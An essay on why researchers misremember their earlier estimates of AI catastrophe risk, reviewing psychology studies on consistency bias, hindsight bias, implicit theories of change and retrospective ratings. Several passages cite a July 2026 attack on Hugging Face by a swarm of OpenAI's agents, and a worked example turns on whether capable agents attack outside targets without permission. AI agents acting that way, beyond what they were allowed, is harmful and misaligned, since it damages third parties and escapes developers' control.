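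Out of 100 party switchers, about 60 remembered their old party correctly, 28 gave their present party as their old one, and 12 made some other mistake. The 28 replaced their old answer completely, whereas people recalling an answer on a scale of 0 to 100 can also shift only part of the way toward their present one.

Recalled votes make voters look more loyal than they are. In a panel that ran from 2009 to 2014, they understated party switching by 14 percentage points, according to Democratic Audit's *The use of voter recall in election studies is unreliable* (2014). Neither education nor interest in politics helped explain who remembered accurately.

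Participants in the 2016 election study recalled both a choice and a rating, so the two can be compared directly. In November, 90% of the Democrats who had supported Clinton in May remembered doing so, and 91% of those who had preferred someone else remembered that they had not supported her. Among Republicans, the figures were 87% for Trump's supporters and 75% for the others. Grady and colleagues found no statistically significant tendency in either party to drift toward remembering support for the eventual nominee, although they had expected one. But the same people's recalled ratings of the candidates followed their present ratings more closely than their past ones.

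Some of the difference comes from the questions themselves. It is easier to pick the right answer out of two than out of 101, and a person can become ten points warmer toward Clinton without starting to support her. But choosing a candidate also gives people something to remember, such as an argument with a relative or a sign in the front garden, while giving a rating of 42 rather than 51 leaves them nothing comparable.

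The effect of elapsed time varies across studies. In two of the studies Smith reviewed, recall became less reliable as the interval grew. In another, the interval made little difference, but the researchers had no original answers to check the recollections against. In the experiments on spanking, recollections shifted strongly toward present beliefs after about two months, so a short interval does little to prevent drift if somebody has been persuaded in the meantime.

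### A specialist's probability

A p(doom) is more like a rating of Clinton than a vote for her, because it is a position on a long scale and few people notice when theirs moves from 10% to 15%. If the political findings carry over, a researcher whose estimate has risen from 10% to 30% will tend to recall an earlier estimate somewhere between the two. If the pull toward the present estimate were two-thirds, as in the spanking experiments, the researcher would recall about 23% (10 + 2/3 × 20), and a rise of 20 points would look like one of 7. This example only illustrates the mechanism, since nobody has measured the figure for AI risk.

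Knowing a subject well may not do much to help people recall their earlier beliefs about it. Better comprehension didn't improve recall among Wolfe and Williams's students, and neither did interest in politics among voters. In Smith's survey, people who had been to college were the least accurate on two of the three subjects, busing and communism, but were accurate on interracial marriage. None of these studies tested people who work on the subject for a living, so the results may not apply to AI risk researchers.

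A specialist's main advantage in recalling her earlier view is that she has probably stated it aloud. Smith conjectured, but did not test, that people could report a past opinion almost as reliably as a current one if they had held it firmly and fixed it in memory by arguing for it. This is plausible for a researcher who defended a figure of 10% at her first conference and still remembers the reaction. It gives less reason to trust the recalled estimate of a researcher who argued that the risk was serious but never mentioned a number.

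A researcher who thinks about AI risk every day also has many chances to replace her old estimate with newer ones. Waldahl and Aardal used Norway's provincial elections, which fall midway between parliamentary ones, to study how well people recall an old preference after acting on a new one. Among party switchers who had already voted for their new party in the provincial election, more than half misreported their earlier parliamentary vote, about twice the error rate of other switchers. By analogy, a researcher who moved from 10% to 30% in 2022 and has repeated the new figure ever since may find it harder to recall the 10% than one who changed her mind last month.

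Researchers and voters may also have different motives. A voter might want to seem loyal, whereas researchers often admire colleagues who change their minds in response to evidence. People's recollections of the COVID-19 pandemic may similarly have suited the side they were on. Waldahl and Aardal found that party switchers made fewer errors in the periods when switching was most common, and they suggest that people felt less need to appear consistent. Remembered beliefs could therefore drift less toward present ones in a field where changing one's mind is respected.

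The amount of drift in a remembered probability also depends on the scale used to measure it, a problem that candidate ratings don't raise. Suppose a researcher wrote 1% in 2019, says 50% now, and recalls having written 9%. In percentage points, her memory has drifted 8 of the 49 points toward her present estimate, or about a sixth of the way. But many people who work with probabilities think in odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. Her odds were 1 to 99 in 2019 and are 1 to 1 now, while the 9% she recalls is about 1 to 10. The odds increase about tenfold from the recorded estimate to the recalled one, and about tenfold again from the recalled one to the present one, so on that scale her memory has drifted about halfway.

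## Does later news change the probability people remember giving?

Researchers who have become more worried since 2019 can often name the news that worried them. The same news may also cause hindsight bias and change the probability they remember giving.

Psychologists use the term hindsight bias for three separate effects. In July 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Suppose our researcher had once written down a 15% chance of something like this happening by then. After the attack, she might remember having written 40% (memory distortion), feel that an attack was bound to happen given how companies were building their agents (inevitability), or feel that she could have seen it coming (foreseeability). One effect can occur without the others. If she looks up her old form, she will know that she wrote 15% but may still feel that the attack was inevitable.

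Foreseeability matters a great deal in court because, as Roese and Vohs (2012) point out, the law in many countries allows a court to judge defendants only on what they could reasonably have known when they acted. For recalled estimates of AI risk, distorted memory is the directly relevant effect. The other two effects matter mainly when a researcher answers a different question, such as what the evidence available in 2019 justified.

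Raising a probability after the event is not always a mistake, either. Fischhoff and Beyth (1974), in *I Knew It Would Happen*, give the example of someone who draws balls from an urn, replacing each one, without knowing how many are red and how many are blue. After drawing two of each, the person would put the chance of blue on the next draw at 50%. If the fifth ball is blue, they should now think the chance was slightly above 50% all along. The attack on Hugging Face may similarly be good evidence that the danger in 2019 was greater than our researcher thought, but it is not evidence about what she wrote on a form that year.

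### Nixon's trips to Peking and Moscow

The classic test of whether people misremember their own predictions is an experiment Fischhoff and Beyth published in 1975. Before President Nixon visited China and then the Soviet Union in the first half of 1972, students at two Israeli universities estimated the probabilities of fifteen possible outcomes of a visit. These included Nixon meeting Mao at least once and the two superpowers agreeing on a joint space programme.

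Between two weeks and several months later, Fischhoff and Beyth unexpectedly asked the students to fill in the same probabilities again. Students who couldn't remember a number were to give the one they would have given on the eve of the trip. They then marked which events they thought had happened, so the researchers could sort the answers by what each student believed. This was useful because the students often disagreed with one another and with the press.

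For events they believed had happened, 74 students mostly remembered giving higher probabilities than they had, and 26 mostly remembered giving lower ones. For events they believed had not happened, 58 mostly remembered giving lower probabilities than they had and 44 higher ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

These counts show how many people erred in each direction, but not by how much. Fischhoff and Beyth also fitted lines through the typical (median) recalled probability for each original one:

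- events believed to have happened: R = 54 + 0.37·X0
- events believed not to have happened: R = 7 + 0.63·X0

| Original probability | Recalled, if the student thought it happened | Recalled, if the student thought it did not |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 58% | 13% |
| 50% | 73% | 39% |
| 90% | 87% | 64% |

The 58% looks extraordinary and may be unreliable, because a few of the medians behind these lines come from five or fewer judgements. Noisy memory could also account for some of the movement, since it tends to pull extreme answers toward the middle. But noise can't explain the gap in the middle row, where students who had originally given the same answer remembered numbers about 34 points apart, depending on what they thought had happened since.

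When Fischhoff and Beyth combined all the events, most of this disappeared. The combined line was 9.4 + 0.87·X0, so a typical student who had said 50% recalled about 53%. A researcher who saw only these combined figures would have concluded that memory was slightly noisy but otherwise accurate.

For events that students believed had happened, the bias appeared in 84% of the students who waited months and 67% of those who waited two weeks, although the difference was on the edge of statistical significance and the groups differed in other ways. For events they believed had not happened, the bias did not increase with the longer wait and, if anything, decreased.

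To explain why non-events would matter less, Fischhoff and Beyth suggest that people may hardly notice reports that something did not happen. They also point out that Nixon could have cancelled the trips, in which case none of the fifteen outcomes would have occurred. The students had to allow for this when they made their predictions. Once the trips had taken place, that possibility was easy to forget, and forgetting it would raise the recalled probability of every outcome, including those that never happened.

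Something similar could easily happen with p(doom). In 2019, a researcher had to allow for the possibility that nobody would build human-level AI for a very long time. If she now thinks it is close, she may leave out that possibility when she reconstructs her old estimate, and so remember a higher number than she gave.

The experiment also included students who had made no predictions. They gave the probabilities they thought they would have given, and Fischhoff and Beyth compared these with the median predictions of the students who had answered in advance. Over 60% leaned toward hindsight bias, much like the students who had made predictions. A researcher who gave no estimate of AI risk in 2019 and now tries to say what hers would have been is in roughly the same position.

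Evidence on this kind of "what would you have said?" question is less settled than textbooks suggest. In another experiment, Fischhoff (1975) told some participants how a story ended and asked them to judge its possible endings as if they didn't know. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, a page in an online atlas of replications, lists three replication attempts. One, with 890 participants, succeeded. The other two failed, and a 2025 report on one of them concluded that the original experiment doesn't replicate well. These failures don't directly challenge the Nixon study's main result, because people in that study had made real predictions that they could remember.

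### Filling in the blanks

Students who had forgotten a prediction had to reconstruct it. In *Hindsight bias*, Hoffrage, Hertwig and Gigerenzer (2000) propose that people do this using knowledge that has changed since they made the prediction. Hindsight bias would then be a side effect of learning, which is otherwise useful.

Hertwig, Fanselow and Hoffrage (2003), in *Hindsight bias*, explain the model with a bet on the 2000 US presidential election. Peter bets that Al Gore will beat George W. Bush. After Bush wins, Peter has forgotten the bet, and when someone reminds him of it, he recalls picking Bush.

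In the model, Peter made his original choice by going through a list of cues, which are facts that help to predict the winner. He starts with the one he trusts most and stops at the first that favours a candidate:

1. Which candidate's party is more likely to keep the economy healthy? Peter doesn't know, so he moves on.
2. Which candidate has charisma? He knows that people find Gore dull, but has no view of Bush, so this doesn't settle it either.
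3. Is either candidate a president running for re-election? Neither is.
4. Which candidate belongs to the party in power? Gore does, so Peter picks Gore.

When Bush wins, Peter supposes that Bush must have had charisma, which fills the gap in his second cue. Asked later about his bet, he can't retrieve it, so he goes through his cues again. This time he stops at charisma, which favours Bush, and he reports that he picked Bush. The result changed one of the facts he used to reconstruct the bet, rather than overwriting a stored memory of it.

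There is some direct support for this. An earlier version of the paper, *Hindsight Bias* (1999), reports two studies in which people's recalled knowledge had shifted toward the answer they had since learned. The model accounted for 75% of the cases in which recollections moved toward or away from the right answer. *On the Factors Shaping Numerical Real-World Estimation* (Kreis, 2025) describes another test, in which Nestler and colleagues asked people to judge strangers' personalities from photographs and then showed them how the strangers had described themselves. The judgements people later recalled relied more than their original ones on visual clues that do predict personality, such as neatness as a sign of conscientiousness. People seem to have reconstructed their old judgements using these better clues.

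Now suppose that in 2019 a form asked our researcher whether the risk of AI catastrophe was over or under 20%. She had three cues, which appear here with the one she trusted most at the top:

| Cue | In 2019 | When she reconstructs her answer in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Do capable AI agents attack outside targets without permission? | Unknown | Yes, which points to over 20% |
| Can researchers reliably read a system's goals from its inner workings? | Unknown | She has already stopped |
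| Has humanity kept control of its earlier dangerous technologies? | Mostly, which points to under 20% | She has already stopped |

In 2019 she skipped two questions she couldn't answer, then put the risk at "under 20%" because of the record with earlier technologies. After the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, she could answer the first question on her list. If she has forgotten her 2019 estimate and works through the list again, she stops at that question and says her estimate was over 20%. She isn't lying, and each step of her reasoning is sensible, but she hasn't noticed that she is using a fact from seven years after the answer she is trying to reconstruct.

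### Nobody knows the outcome

Peter learned who won the election, and the students learned whether Nixon met Mao. Nobody yet knows whether AI will cause a catastrophe, so it is fair to ask whether hindsight bias about it is even possible.

The objection succeeds against some explanations of the bias. One is that people start from the correct answer and adjust away from it, but not far enough. A researcher can't do this for AI catastrophe because she doesn't know the correct answer. Another is that people try to make sense of an outcome, so they remember the facts that fit it and forget the ones that don't. This explanation also applies only after something has happened.

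Peter needed the election result for the first step of the updating model, filling in Bush's charisma. The second step, going through the list again, requires only that something on the list has changed. Our researcher learned about the behaviour of AI agents directly from the news, without knowing how AI will turn out.

In *Hindsight bias in the absence of outcome knowledge* (2021), Kreis, Pachur and Groß tested whether new facts alone can change the estimates people remember giving. They asked 292 people to estimate the populations of 32 countries and later to recall their estimates. In between, one group saw the correct populations of those countries, and another saw only the populations of other countries. A third saw the same numbers as the first, but labeled as film budgets. A fourth saw no figures.

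People who saw the correct answers recalled their estimates as more accurate than they had been. Someone who had guessed 35 million for a country of 47 million might recall having guessed 39 million. People who saw only other countries' populations showed the bias too, but people who saw the correct answers and thought they were film budgets did not. The bias depended on whether people could learn something about populations from the figures.

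Kreis, Hermann and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight bias through knowledge updating*, later repeated the design on a different subject, asking 300 people to estimate how much sugar various foods contain. Learning about other foods again distorted people's memories of their estimates, but seeing numbers falsely labeled as the longitudes of European cities did not.

So hindsight bias can occur without a known outcome, but the experiments don't fully establish how. The 2021 study could not rule out that people had started from a similar country's population, which would be a more elaborate form of anchoring. Kreis also notes that people's recollections moved less toward the truth than their estimates for new items did. If people had simply made a new estimate and called it the old one, both should have moved about equally. Perhaps people still remembered something of their original estimate,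 or reflected on how little they used to know.

Estimates of country populations are also much easier to check than estimates of AI risk. Someone who tends to guess too low can see that from a list of the actual populations. A single AI incident might justify a large change in p(doom), a small one, or none, and nobody can check which. The experiments make it likely that evidence can distort a recalled p(doom), but they give little idea of how much.

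There is a second answer to the objection, which relies on nothing more exotic than the Nixon study. The catastrophe has no known outcome, but many of the events that people once thought would make it more or less likely do. Suppose that in 2019 our researcher saw a 20% chance that capable agents would attack outside targets without permission. She thought the risk of catastrophe would be 35% if they did and 5% if they did not. Her overall estimate was then:

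0.2 × 35% + 0.8 × 5% = 11%

After the attack, her present estimate is 35%. She correctly remembers how much she thought depended on the agents' behaviour, but ordinary hindsight bias affects her memory of how likely she thought an attack was. She believes she gave it a 60% chance, halfway between the 20% she gave and certainty. When she reconstructs her overall estimate, she gets:

0.6 × 35% + 0.4 × 5% = 23%

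Her recall error is +12 percentage points. She misremembers her p(doom) because she has learned the outcome of an intermediate step towards an AI catastrophe, even though she does not know whether the catastrophe itself will happen.

This looks exactly like consistency bias, since 23% is halfway between 11% and 35%. Fischhoff and Beyth's explanation of hindsight bias partly combines the two biases. They suggest that people trying to recall an old prediction get stuck in their present state of mind, or start from how likely the event seems now and don't adjust enough. To separate the two biases, a study would need to ask researchers about intermediate developments as well as the final outcome, and compare people who have the same p(doom) today but reached it through different news.

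### Reassuring news

If agents had instead spent years respecting every limit their developers set, the same bias would have worked in reverse. Our researcher's present estimate would be 5%. She would remember having thought an attack less likely than she did, and if that memory had moved halfway to zero, she would put the old figure at 10%:

0.1 × 35% + 0.9 × 5% = 8%

Her recall error would be −3 points. The bias is as strong as before, and again moves her remembered estimate halfway to her present one. But the error is only a quarter of the size, because she never expected an attack and so good behaviour gave her little reason to change her estimate. People can misremember by more when the news contradicts their original view, as when someone relaxed gets bad news or someone alarmed gets good news.

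The direction of hindsight bias in this field therefore depends on whether the news is alarming or reassuring. A run of alarming incidents should make researchers remember their early estimates as higher than they were, so any increase since then would look smaller. A run of successes in safety research should make them remember their estimates as lower than they were, which would hide part of a decline. The Nixon study suggests this second effect might be weaker, at least when the reassuring news is that something didn't happen. A paper that demonstrates a working safety technique is an event, so researchers may remember it better than another year without a disaster.

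Some forecasts of catastrophe have known outcomes. If a researcher wrote in 2019 that there was a 5% chance of human extinction from AI by 2025, the deadline has passed and extinction did not happen. Because people can only look back on an extinction forecast if they survived, knowing the outcome can only make them remember a lower probability than they gave. Most researchers give p(doom) a distant deadline or none, so this probably affects few of the numbers that interviewers ask about.

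More often, two researchers take opposite lessons from the same event. One might see the attack on Hugging Face as proof that developers can't control their agents. Another might be relieved that it ended so far short of a catastrophe, and conclude that society gets warnings before things go badly wrong. The first should remember giving a higher early estimate than they did, and the second a lower one. Their errors could cancel out in a survey average, as errors largely did when Fischhoff and Beyth combined events that had happened with events that had not. To correct the answers, a survey would have to ask each researcher how they interpreted the news since 2019.

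### Does expertise help?

The students in the Nixon experiment believed that 10% of the events they had originally given no chance had happened, as had 16% of those they had given a 5% chance. But they believed that hardly any of the events they remembered considering unlikely had happened. The CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence cites the experiment in a text for intelligence analysts, and adds that analysts rarely appear, or allow themselves to appear, very surprised by the events they follow.

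Fischhoff and Beyth worried that misremembering forecasts in this way would stop people learning. A forecaster who gave an event 30% but remembers giving it 50% may decide that she more or less knew it was coming, and only needs to take her 50% forecasts more seriously. The next event to which she gives 30% will then surprise her again.

More experienced people seem to have less hindsight bias. Hertwig and colleagues describe a meta-analysis of 128 studies by Christensen-Szalanski and Willham (1991), in which the bias was smaller when participants were more familiar with the task. The correlation of 0.42 measures the effect of familiarity, which is medium to large, rather than the size of the bias itself. The "familiar" studies included one in which doctors judged how likely they would have thought each of four diagnoses.

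The updating model can explain this, because people who know a lot at the outset have fewer gaps for later news to fill. In computer simulations of the model, Hertwig and colleagues found that more complete knowledge reduced hindsight bias, and that even false knowledge could do so, presumably because it also fills gaps.

This protection may extend only partly to specialists in AI risk. A doctor who judges a case history has seen similar patients before and knows how their illnesses turned out. In 2019, a specialist in AI risk knew the arguments far better than an outsider did, but nobody had the most important evidence, which was how highly capable agents behave, because nobody had built any. She may be unlikely to misremember what she thought of the arguments, but more likely to misremember the parts of her estimate that depended on how later systems would behave.

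*Preregistration and the Hindsight Bias* (Rubin) describes a study in which Blank and colleagues (2026) asked 351 people presenting posters at conferences how expected their results had been. Some had preregistered their studies, which means they had publicly recorded their questions and planned analysis before seeing the results. If researchers tend to think they knew the answer all along, and a written record reduces that tendency, those who had preregistered should have found their results less expected. The correlation between preregistering and finding the results expected was −0.01. Blank and colleagues concluded that psychologists, themselves included, had overestimated how general hindsight bias is.

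The result counts against assuming that every researcher's memory shifts toward later news. But the presenters may have had little hindsight bias, or they may have had plenty and never checked what they had registered. The study also measured how expected a result felt and did not compare remembered probabilities with recorded ones. A presenter who says she expected her result could be right and still not know whether she would have given it a 60% or 90% probability.

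## When does memory invent a change of mind?

Consistency bias makes a change of mind look smaller than it was, but people can also remember a change that never happened. In *Getting What You Want by Revising What You Had* (1984), Conway and Ross asked students who had signed up for a study-skills course to rate their own skills, then randomly assigned them to take the course straight away or join a waiting list. When the course ended, both groups tried to recall their original ratings.

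The students on the waiting list made errors in no particular direction when recalling how they had rated their skills. Those who had taken the course remembered rating their skills lower than they actually had. They also reported more improvement than the waiting students and expected better grades, but the course had no effect on their grades. They seem to have perceived an improvement because they remembered a lower starting point.

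### Reasoning back from the present

Michael Ross set out a general explanation in 1989. Someone who can't retrieve an old opinion starts from her present one, which comes to mind easily. She then considers whether she is likely to have changed since, and in which direction. What she assumes about this is her implicit theory of change, which she may never have put into words. She adjusts her present opinion by the change she assumes and reports the result as a memory.

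If a researcher assumes she hasn't changed her mind, she reports her present opinion as her earlier one. Steven Kelman, in *The Impact of Sample Attrition and Retrospective Recall Bias on Frequency Distributions*, cites Niemi and colleagues (1980), who interviewed the same people about politics twice, four years apart. In that time, 22.4% changed the party they identified with, but only 3.6% recalled having identified differently before.

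In the notation used for p(doom), a researcher who relies entirely on this kind of reasoning recalls:

R = X1 − assumed change

Her recall error is R − X0, so substituting for R gives:

recall error = (X1 − X0) − assumed change = actual change − assumed change

Suppose our researcher wrote 10% in 2019 and says 30% now, an actual rise of 20 points. Her recalled estimate depends on what she assumes about herself:

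| What she assumes | Assumed rise | She recalls | Recall error |
|---|---|---|---|
| "My views on this are stable" | 0 points | 30% | +20 points |
| "Everyone has become somewhat more worried" | 10 points | 20% | +10 points |
| "I was a sceptic when I joined" | 28 points | 2% | −8 points |

Under the assumption in the middle row, she remembers only half of her change. A colleague who made the same assumption but had stayed at 30% would remember a ten-point rise that never happened. A theory of growth therefore exaggerates change only in people who have changed less than they assume.

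An assumption shared by a whole field is easy to miss. In the regression for consistency bias, it appears in the constant, a, and the pull of present opinion, c, can also be high. The Americans who overstated their past hostility to communism may have shared the assumption that everybody used to be more anti-communist.

It is hard to predict which theory a researcher will apply. *Implicit Theories and Context in Personal Recollection*, a study of Romanians' memories of their political past, points out that Ross accepted that people use these theories only under certain conditions but did not explore them. A researcher who has kept the same job and friends since 2019 might assume that her opinions have stayed the same too. But after seven years of startling news about AI, she may think that any reasonable person would have changed their mind.

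### Unflattering memories of an earlier self

People tend to think they have improved even when they haven't taken a course. In *From chump to champ* (2001), Wilson and Ross report six studies in which people were more critical of their distant past selves than of their present ones. In one of these studies, people remembered their past selves as worse even though ratings from the earlier time showed no improvement. People also saw more improvement in themselves than in their siblings or acquaintances over the same period.

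Wilson and Ross think the motive is self-regard. A person who can't honestly rate herself highly today can still feel good about how much she has improved. In *How do people's perceptions of their former selves affect their current self-appraisals?*, Wilson tested whether people rate themselves differently when the past feels more distant. She selected students who said they used to be socially unsuccessful, and led some to see that time as distant and others as recent. Students who saw it as distant rated their present social success more highly, perhaps because they no longer counted the old failures as their own.

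*A Cognitive–Ecological Approach to Temporal Self-Appraisals* (Baldwin, Alves and Unkelbach, 2024) offers an explanation that doesn't depend on people wanting to protect their self-regard. It assumes that bad qualities are more varied than good ones, and that people tend to keep their good qualities over time. Someone who looks for ways she used to be different will therefore mostly find faults she has since lost. The paper's six experiments, with 1,796 participants, produced no evidence that people were trying to protect their self-regard. If this explanation is right, asking a researcher how her views have *changed* may be enough to bring her earlier mistakes to mind.

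These findings carry over only if researchers consider their present estimate wiser than their earlier one, since a lower p(doom) isn't a character flaw. Many probably do, because few people hold an opinion they consider worse than the one they gave up. A researcher whose estimate is 30% today might then remember her younger self as naive and recall her old estimate as lower than it was. One who has become less worried might instead remember her younger self as easily frightened and recall her old estimate as higher than it was.

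But people don't always invent improvement. Molouki, Bartels and Urminsky (2017), in *A Longitudinal Study of Differences between Predicted, Actual, and Remembered Personal Change*, asked two groups of students to rate their personality and values and later to recall those ratings. The first group, 155 students, recalled them after a year. The second, 203 students who were about to graduate, recalled them after four months and also took general-knowledge quizzes. Averaged over all the measures, the improvement people remembered almost exactly matched the improvement in their ratings. The first group remembered too much improvement, but the second remembered the right amount or too little.

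When the researchers ignored the direction of change, the same students remembered changing less than their ratings showed, by about half a standard deviation. For example, a student who had become ten points more outgoing and ten points less conscientious had changed by ten points on each trait, even with no improvement on balance. Some of the gap between memory and ratings is probably an artefact, because random variation between two ratings looks like real change. A ten-item personality questionnaire was the only measure that didn't follow the general pattern, and it was also more reliable over two weeks than the five-item version.

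The students on the study-skills course had a much more specific reason to expect improvement than someone who is just a year older. That may explain why they misremembered in one direction and Molouki's students, on average, did not. People who join the AI safety field are probably somewhere between the two groups. They read a lot of material written to change their minds about the risk, but nobody tells them that their p(doom) will be higher by the end.

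### How converts learn to tell their story

A person's theory of how she has changed can also come from the people around her. Sociologists of religion noticed this in converts' accounts of their earlier lives. James Beckford's *Accounting for Conversion* (1978) analysed how Jehovah's Witnesses in Britain described joining the movement. They tended to describe gradual progress through study, and seldom a sudden religious experience. The movement taught that people come to the truth in this same gradual way.

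In *The Sociology of Conversion* (1984), David Snow and Richard Machalek argue that converts generally reconstruct their biographies. Episodes that once seemed unimportant become signs of what was coming, and a life that seemed tolerable at the time is remembered as one of confusion or error. Snow and Machalek therefore advise researchers to study these accounts as a result of conversion and to be wary of using them as evidence of its causes.

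In the collection edited by Schwarz and Sudman, Ross and Buehler write that people can adapt their memories to an audience by mentioning only the memories that suit the occasion, reinterpreting what happened, or embellishing it. A convert can tell a thoroughly conventional conversion story without lying, using only the first two.

Such a story may also convince the person telling it. Ross and Buehler suggest that people judge a memory by whether it is vivid, detailed and coherent, whether everyone in it acts in character, and whether it agrees with other people's memories. They describe a married couple who met in an airport waiting room when the woman sat down beside the man. He remembered plenty of empty seats, while she remembered taking the only one left. Both went on believing their own version, but each knew that the other remembered it differently. Nobody else can remember what a researcher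 privately thought about AI in 2019, so she may never have a reason to question her account.

Researchers often describe their past views of AI risk in one of two forms, "I was a sceptic until…" or "I always thought so". If newcomers learn these forms from colleagues, research on conversion suggests some predictions, but nobody seems to have tested them in AI safety.

The story "I was a sceptic until…" needs a low starting estimate and an event that changed the person's mind. People who tell it should recall lower estimates than they recorded, giving a negative recall error. Their turning points should also cluster around events that their group already considers important, such as the release of ChatGPT, even if their recorded estimates rose at some other time. The story "I always thought so" has no turning point, so people who tell it after their estimates have risen should recall too high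 a starting estimate. In a single person, this would look exactly like consistency bias. The group's influence would show only in a comparison of many people, if members of the same organisation told similar stories while their records differed.

The word "sceptic" is also a problem because its meaning depends on whom a person is compared with. A researcher who put the risk from AI at 10% in 2019 might call herself a former sceptic among colleagues who put it at 60%, although her friends outside the field would have found 10% alarming. Her account could be true and still lead an interviewer to record her 2019 estimate as 1%.

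It would also be a mistake to explain away every account of a changed mind, because an account can follow a conventional form and still be accurate. Religious converts do convert, and plenty of AI researchers really were unworried until they came across a paper or model that worried them.

### Officials who remembered resisting

Kelman's study gives some reason to take such stories seriously. In 1993, the US government began to reform how its agencies bought goods and services, encouraging officials to use more initiative. About five years later, Kelman, who had helped lead the reform, surveyed staff in the buying offices. Among other things, he asked whether they had first tried reform only because their boss told them to.

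Among people who now supported the reform, 36% agreed, and another 19% had mixed feelings. Kelman therefore counts 55% of current supporters as people who remembered starting out as sceptics or fence-sitters. If they had simply projected their present attitudes into the past, hardly any of them should have. (The question measures obedience more than scepticism, though, since a person can try something on orders before having any opinion of it.)

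Kelman had no answers from 1993 to compare with these memories, so he looked for other signs that they were more than guesses. People were far more likely to recall having been sceptical when they first tried reform than to recall a bad experience of it, which suggests that they considered the two questions separately. Some people who had forgotten also apparently admitted it, since 14% and 18% said they didn't know or left the answer blank on those two questions, compared with 11% on a similar question about their present view.

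Kelman's best evidence comes from people's personalities. Those who tended to defer to authority were more likely to recall having tried reform only on orders (a correlation of 0.22), but deference was almost uncorrelated with whether they supported reform now (−0.04). Kelman expected such a difference because those in authority mostly backed the old system in 1993 and the new one five years later. Similarly, people's scores for venturesomeness had a correlation of 0.28 with their recalled reaction and 0.03 with their present view. If the recalled reactions had been copies of present attitudes, the two correlations in each pair should have been about the same.

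These officials might have remembered accurately because the reform changed their daily work and the question was about a particular occasion when they did something new. Kelman cites Markus's finding that people made smaller errors when recalling attitudes that were more salient to them. He also notes that people may describe an unpopular opinion more honestly years later than they would have when they held it. For example, someone who disliked the old purchasing rules in 1992 might not have told a surveyor at the time.

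Much of this applies to a researcher who changed careers because of AI risk. She is more likely to remember whether she needed persuading than what she thought about some foreign policy question that year. But she has to recall a percentage, not just a broad reaction as the officials did.

The evidence is also consistent with an implicit theory of change. Kelman's results rule out pure projection of present attitudes, but officials who supported the reform may have assumed that most people needed some convincing and inferred that they did too. Kelman allows that supporters may remember the years before the reform as worse than they were. Even the personality results could come from inference, because a person who knows she is cautious might reason that she probably waited for orders.

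Kelman's sample also included only people who still worked there. He expected this to make early support look too high, because people who disliked the reform had more reason to leave. Nearly all the heads of local offices told him that staff who took redundancy payments had been no more opposed to it than those who stayed. But staff described 8% of their previous supervisors as critical of the reform, compared with 2% of supervisors who had been there throughout. Kelman thinks this gap is exaggerated, because the supervisors who stayed had five years to warm to the reform.

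### When the later answer might be better

The discussion so far treats the recorded estimate as the standard and the recalled one as a possible mistake. People who evaluate training courses have often argued the opposite. Howard (1980), in *Response-Shift Bias*, describes how a course can change the standard by which people judge themselves. Suppose a manager rates her listening skills at 8 out of 10, then takes a course and discovers how often she interrupts. She works on it and becomes a better listener, but now rates herself 7, so comparing the two ratings would wrongly suggest that the course made her worse.

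This is a response shift, a change in how a person understands a question or uses its scale. Howard and colleagues (1979) proposed handling it with a retrospective pretest, which some researchers call a then-test. At the end of the course, people rate themselves first as they are now, then as they were before the course. The manager might give herself 7 and 4, and the 3-point difference is meaningful because she applies the same standard to both. *Back to the future* (2020), a review of the method, calls the existence of response-shift bias undisputed.

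The strongest argument for the method is that people sometimes can't answer a question properly until later. *Developing a patient-centered outcome measure for complementary and alternative medicine therapies II* reports that patients made remarks such as "I never knew that I could feel like this". Such a patient might have rated her wellbeing at 8 before treatment because she didn't know what a 10 was like. Nimon, Zigarmi and Allen (2011) add that psychologists have also used retrospective ratings to detect other distortions in first answers, including those caused by a wish to make a good impression.

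A newcomer to AI risk may be in the same position. Suppose that in 2019 a form asked our researcher for the probability of an "AI catastrophe", and she thought this meant AI killing everyone. She also worried that people might survive but permanently lose control of their future to AI systems, but it didn't occur to her to include that. Today she counts both:

| | What she believed in 2019 | What she believes now |
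|---|---|---|
| AI kills everyone | 2% | 10% |
| People survive but permanently lose control | 8% | 20% |
| Her answer to the question | 2% | 30% |

Her later written answer is 28 points higher than her earlier one. If an interviewer now asks how likely she thought an AI catastrophe was in 2019, she might apply her present definition and say 10%. That is 8 points off what she wrote on the form, but it is a better baseline than the form's figure for measuring how her beliefs have changed, because her estimate of the combined risk rose by 20 points, from 10% to 30%.

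A change in how a researcher uses the probability scale could have a similar effect. A newcomer who writes 50% may mean that she has no idea. Once she has learned to think in probabilities, she might say that 10% would have better described how worried she was.

There is some evidence that retrospective ratings can be more accurate. Nakonezny and Rodgers compared both methods with an objective measure of how much people had changed, and the retrospective ratings came closer. They also found that defining the points on a scale helped reduce response shift.

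### The expectation of improvement

The case against retrospective pretests begins with their arithmetic. *Increased Effect Sizes in a Mindfulness- and Yoga-Based Intervention* (2023) calculates response shift by subtracting the then-test rating from the original one. In the notation for p(doom), that is:

response shift = X0 − R

This difference is recall error with the sign reversed. If a person rates her earlier self lower than she did at the time, an evaluator can conclude that she overrated herself at first, and a memory researcher can conclude that she has misremembered. The difference alone isn't enough to tell who is right. In the mindfulness study, the programme's benefits looked larger after the adjustment. We would expect that if people had learned to judge themselves better, but also if they had come to believe that the programme worked.

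Conway and Ross's study shows how the second possibility can arise. An evaluator who had only the students' recalled and present ratings would have decided that the study-skills course was a success. As a defender of retrospective ratings could point out, the course may well have taught the students what good studying involves and so made them realise that their old habits were poor. But Conway and Ross had asked them to recall the ratings they gave, and learning more about studying did not change those ratings.

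An interviewer who asks about p(doom) therefore needs to say whether the question is about the number on the form or how the researcher now judges her old state of mind. In the example above, the right answers are 2% and 10% respectively. A researcher who believes that working in the field made her aware of the risk might answer the second question with 4%, and the interviewer couldn't tell from that number whether it came from a better understanding of the question or from her theory of how she has changed.

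The researcher may not have considered a permanent loss of control in 2019. If she hadn't, she had no 8% estimate for it to add to her answer, and by reporting 10% she would include an opinion she didn't hold at the time.

Researchers tried to measure the two influences separately in a study of medical students, *Assessment of two different types of bias*. Students' retrospective ratings of their initial performance were slightly lower than the ratings they had given at the start, so they appeared to have gained 3.3% more. Some students could see their "then" and "now" ratings side by side, which increased the apparent gain by a further 1.4%. Both increases were small, and the second may reflect an implicit theory of change, since a student who believes she has learned a lot can choose ratings far enough apart to show it.

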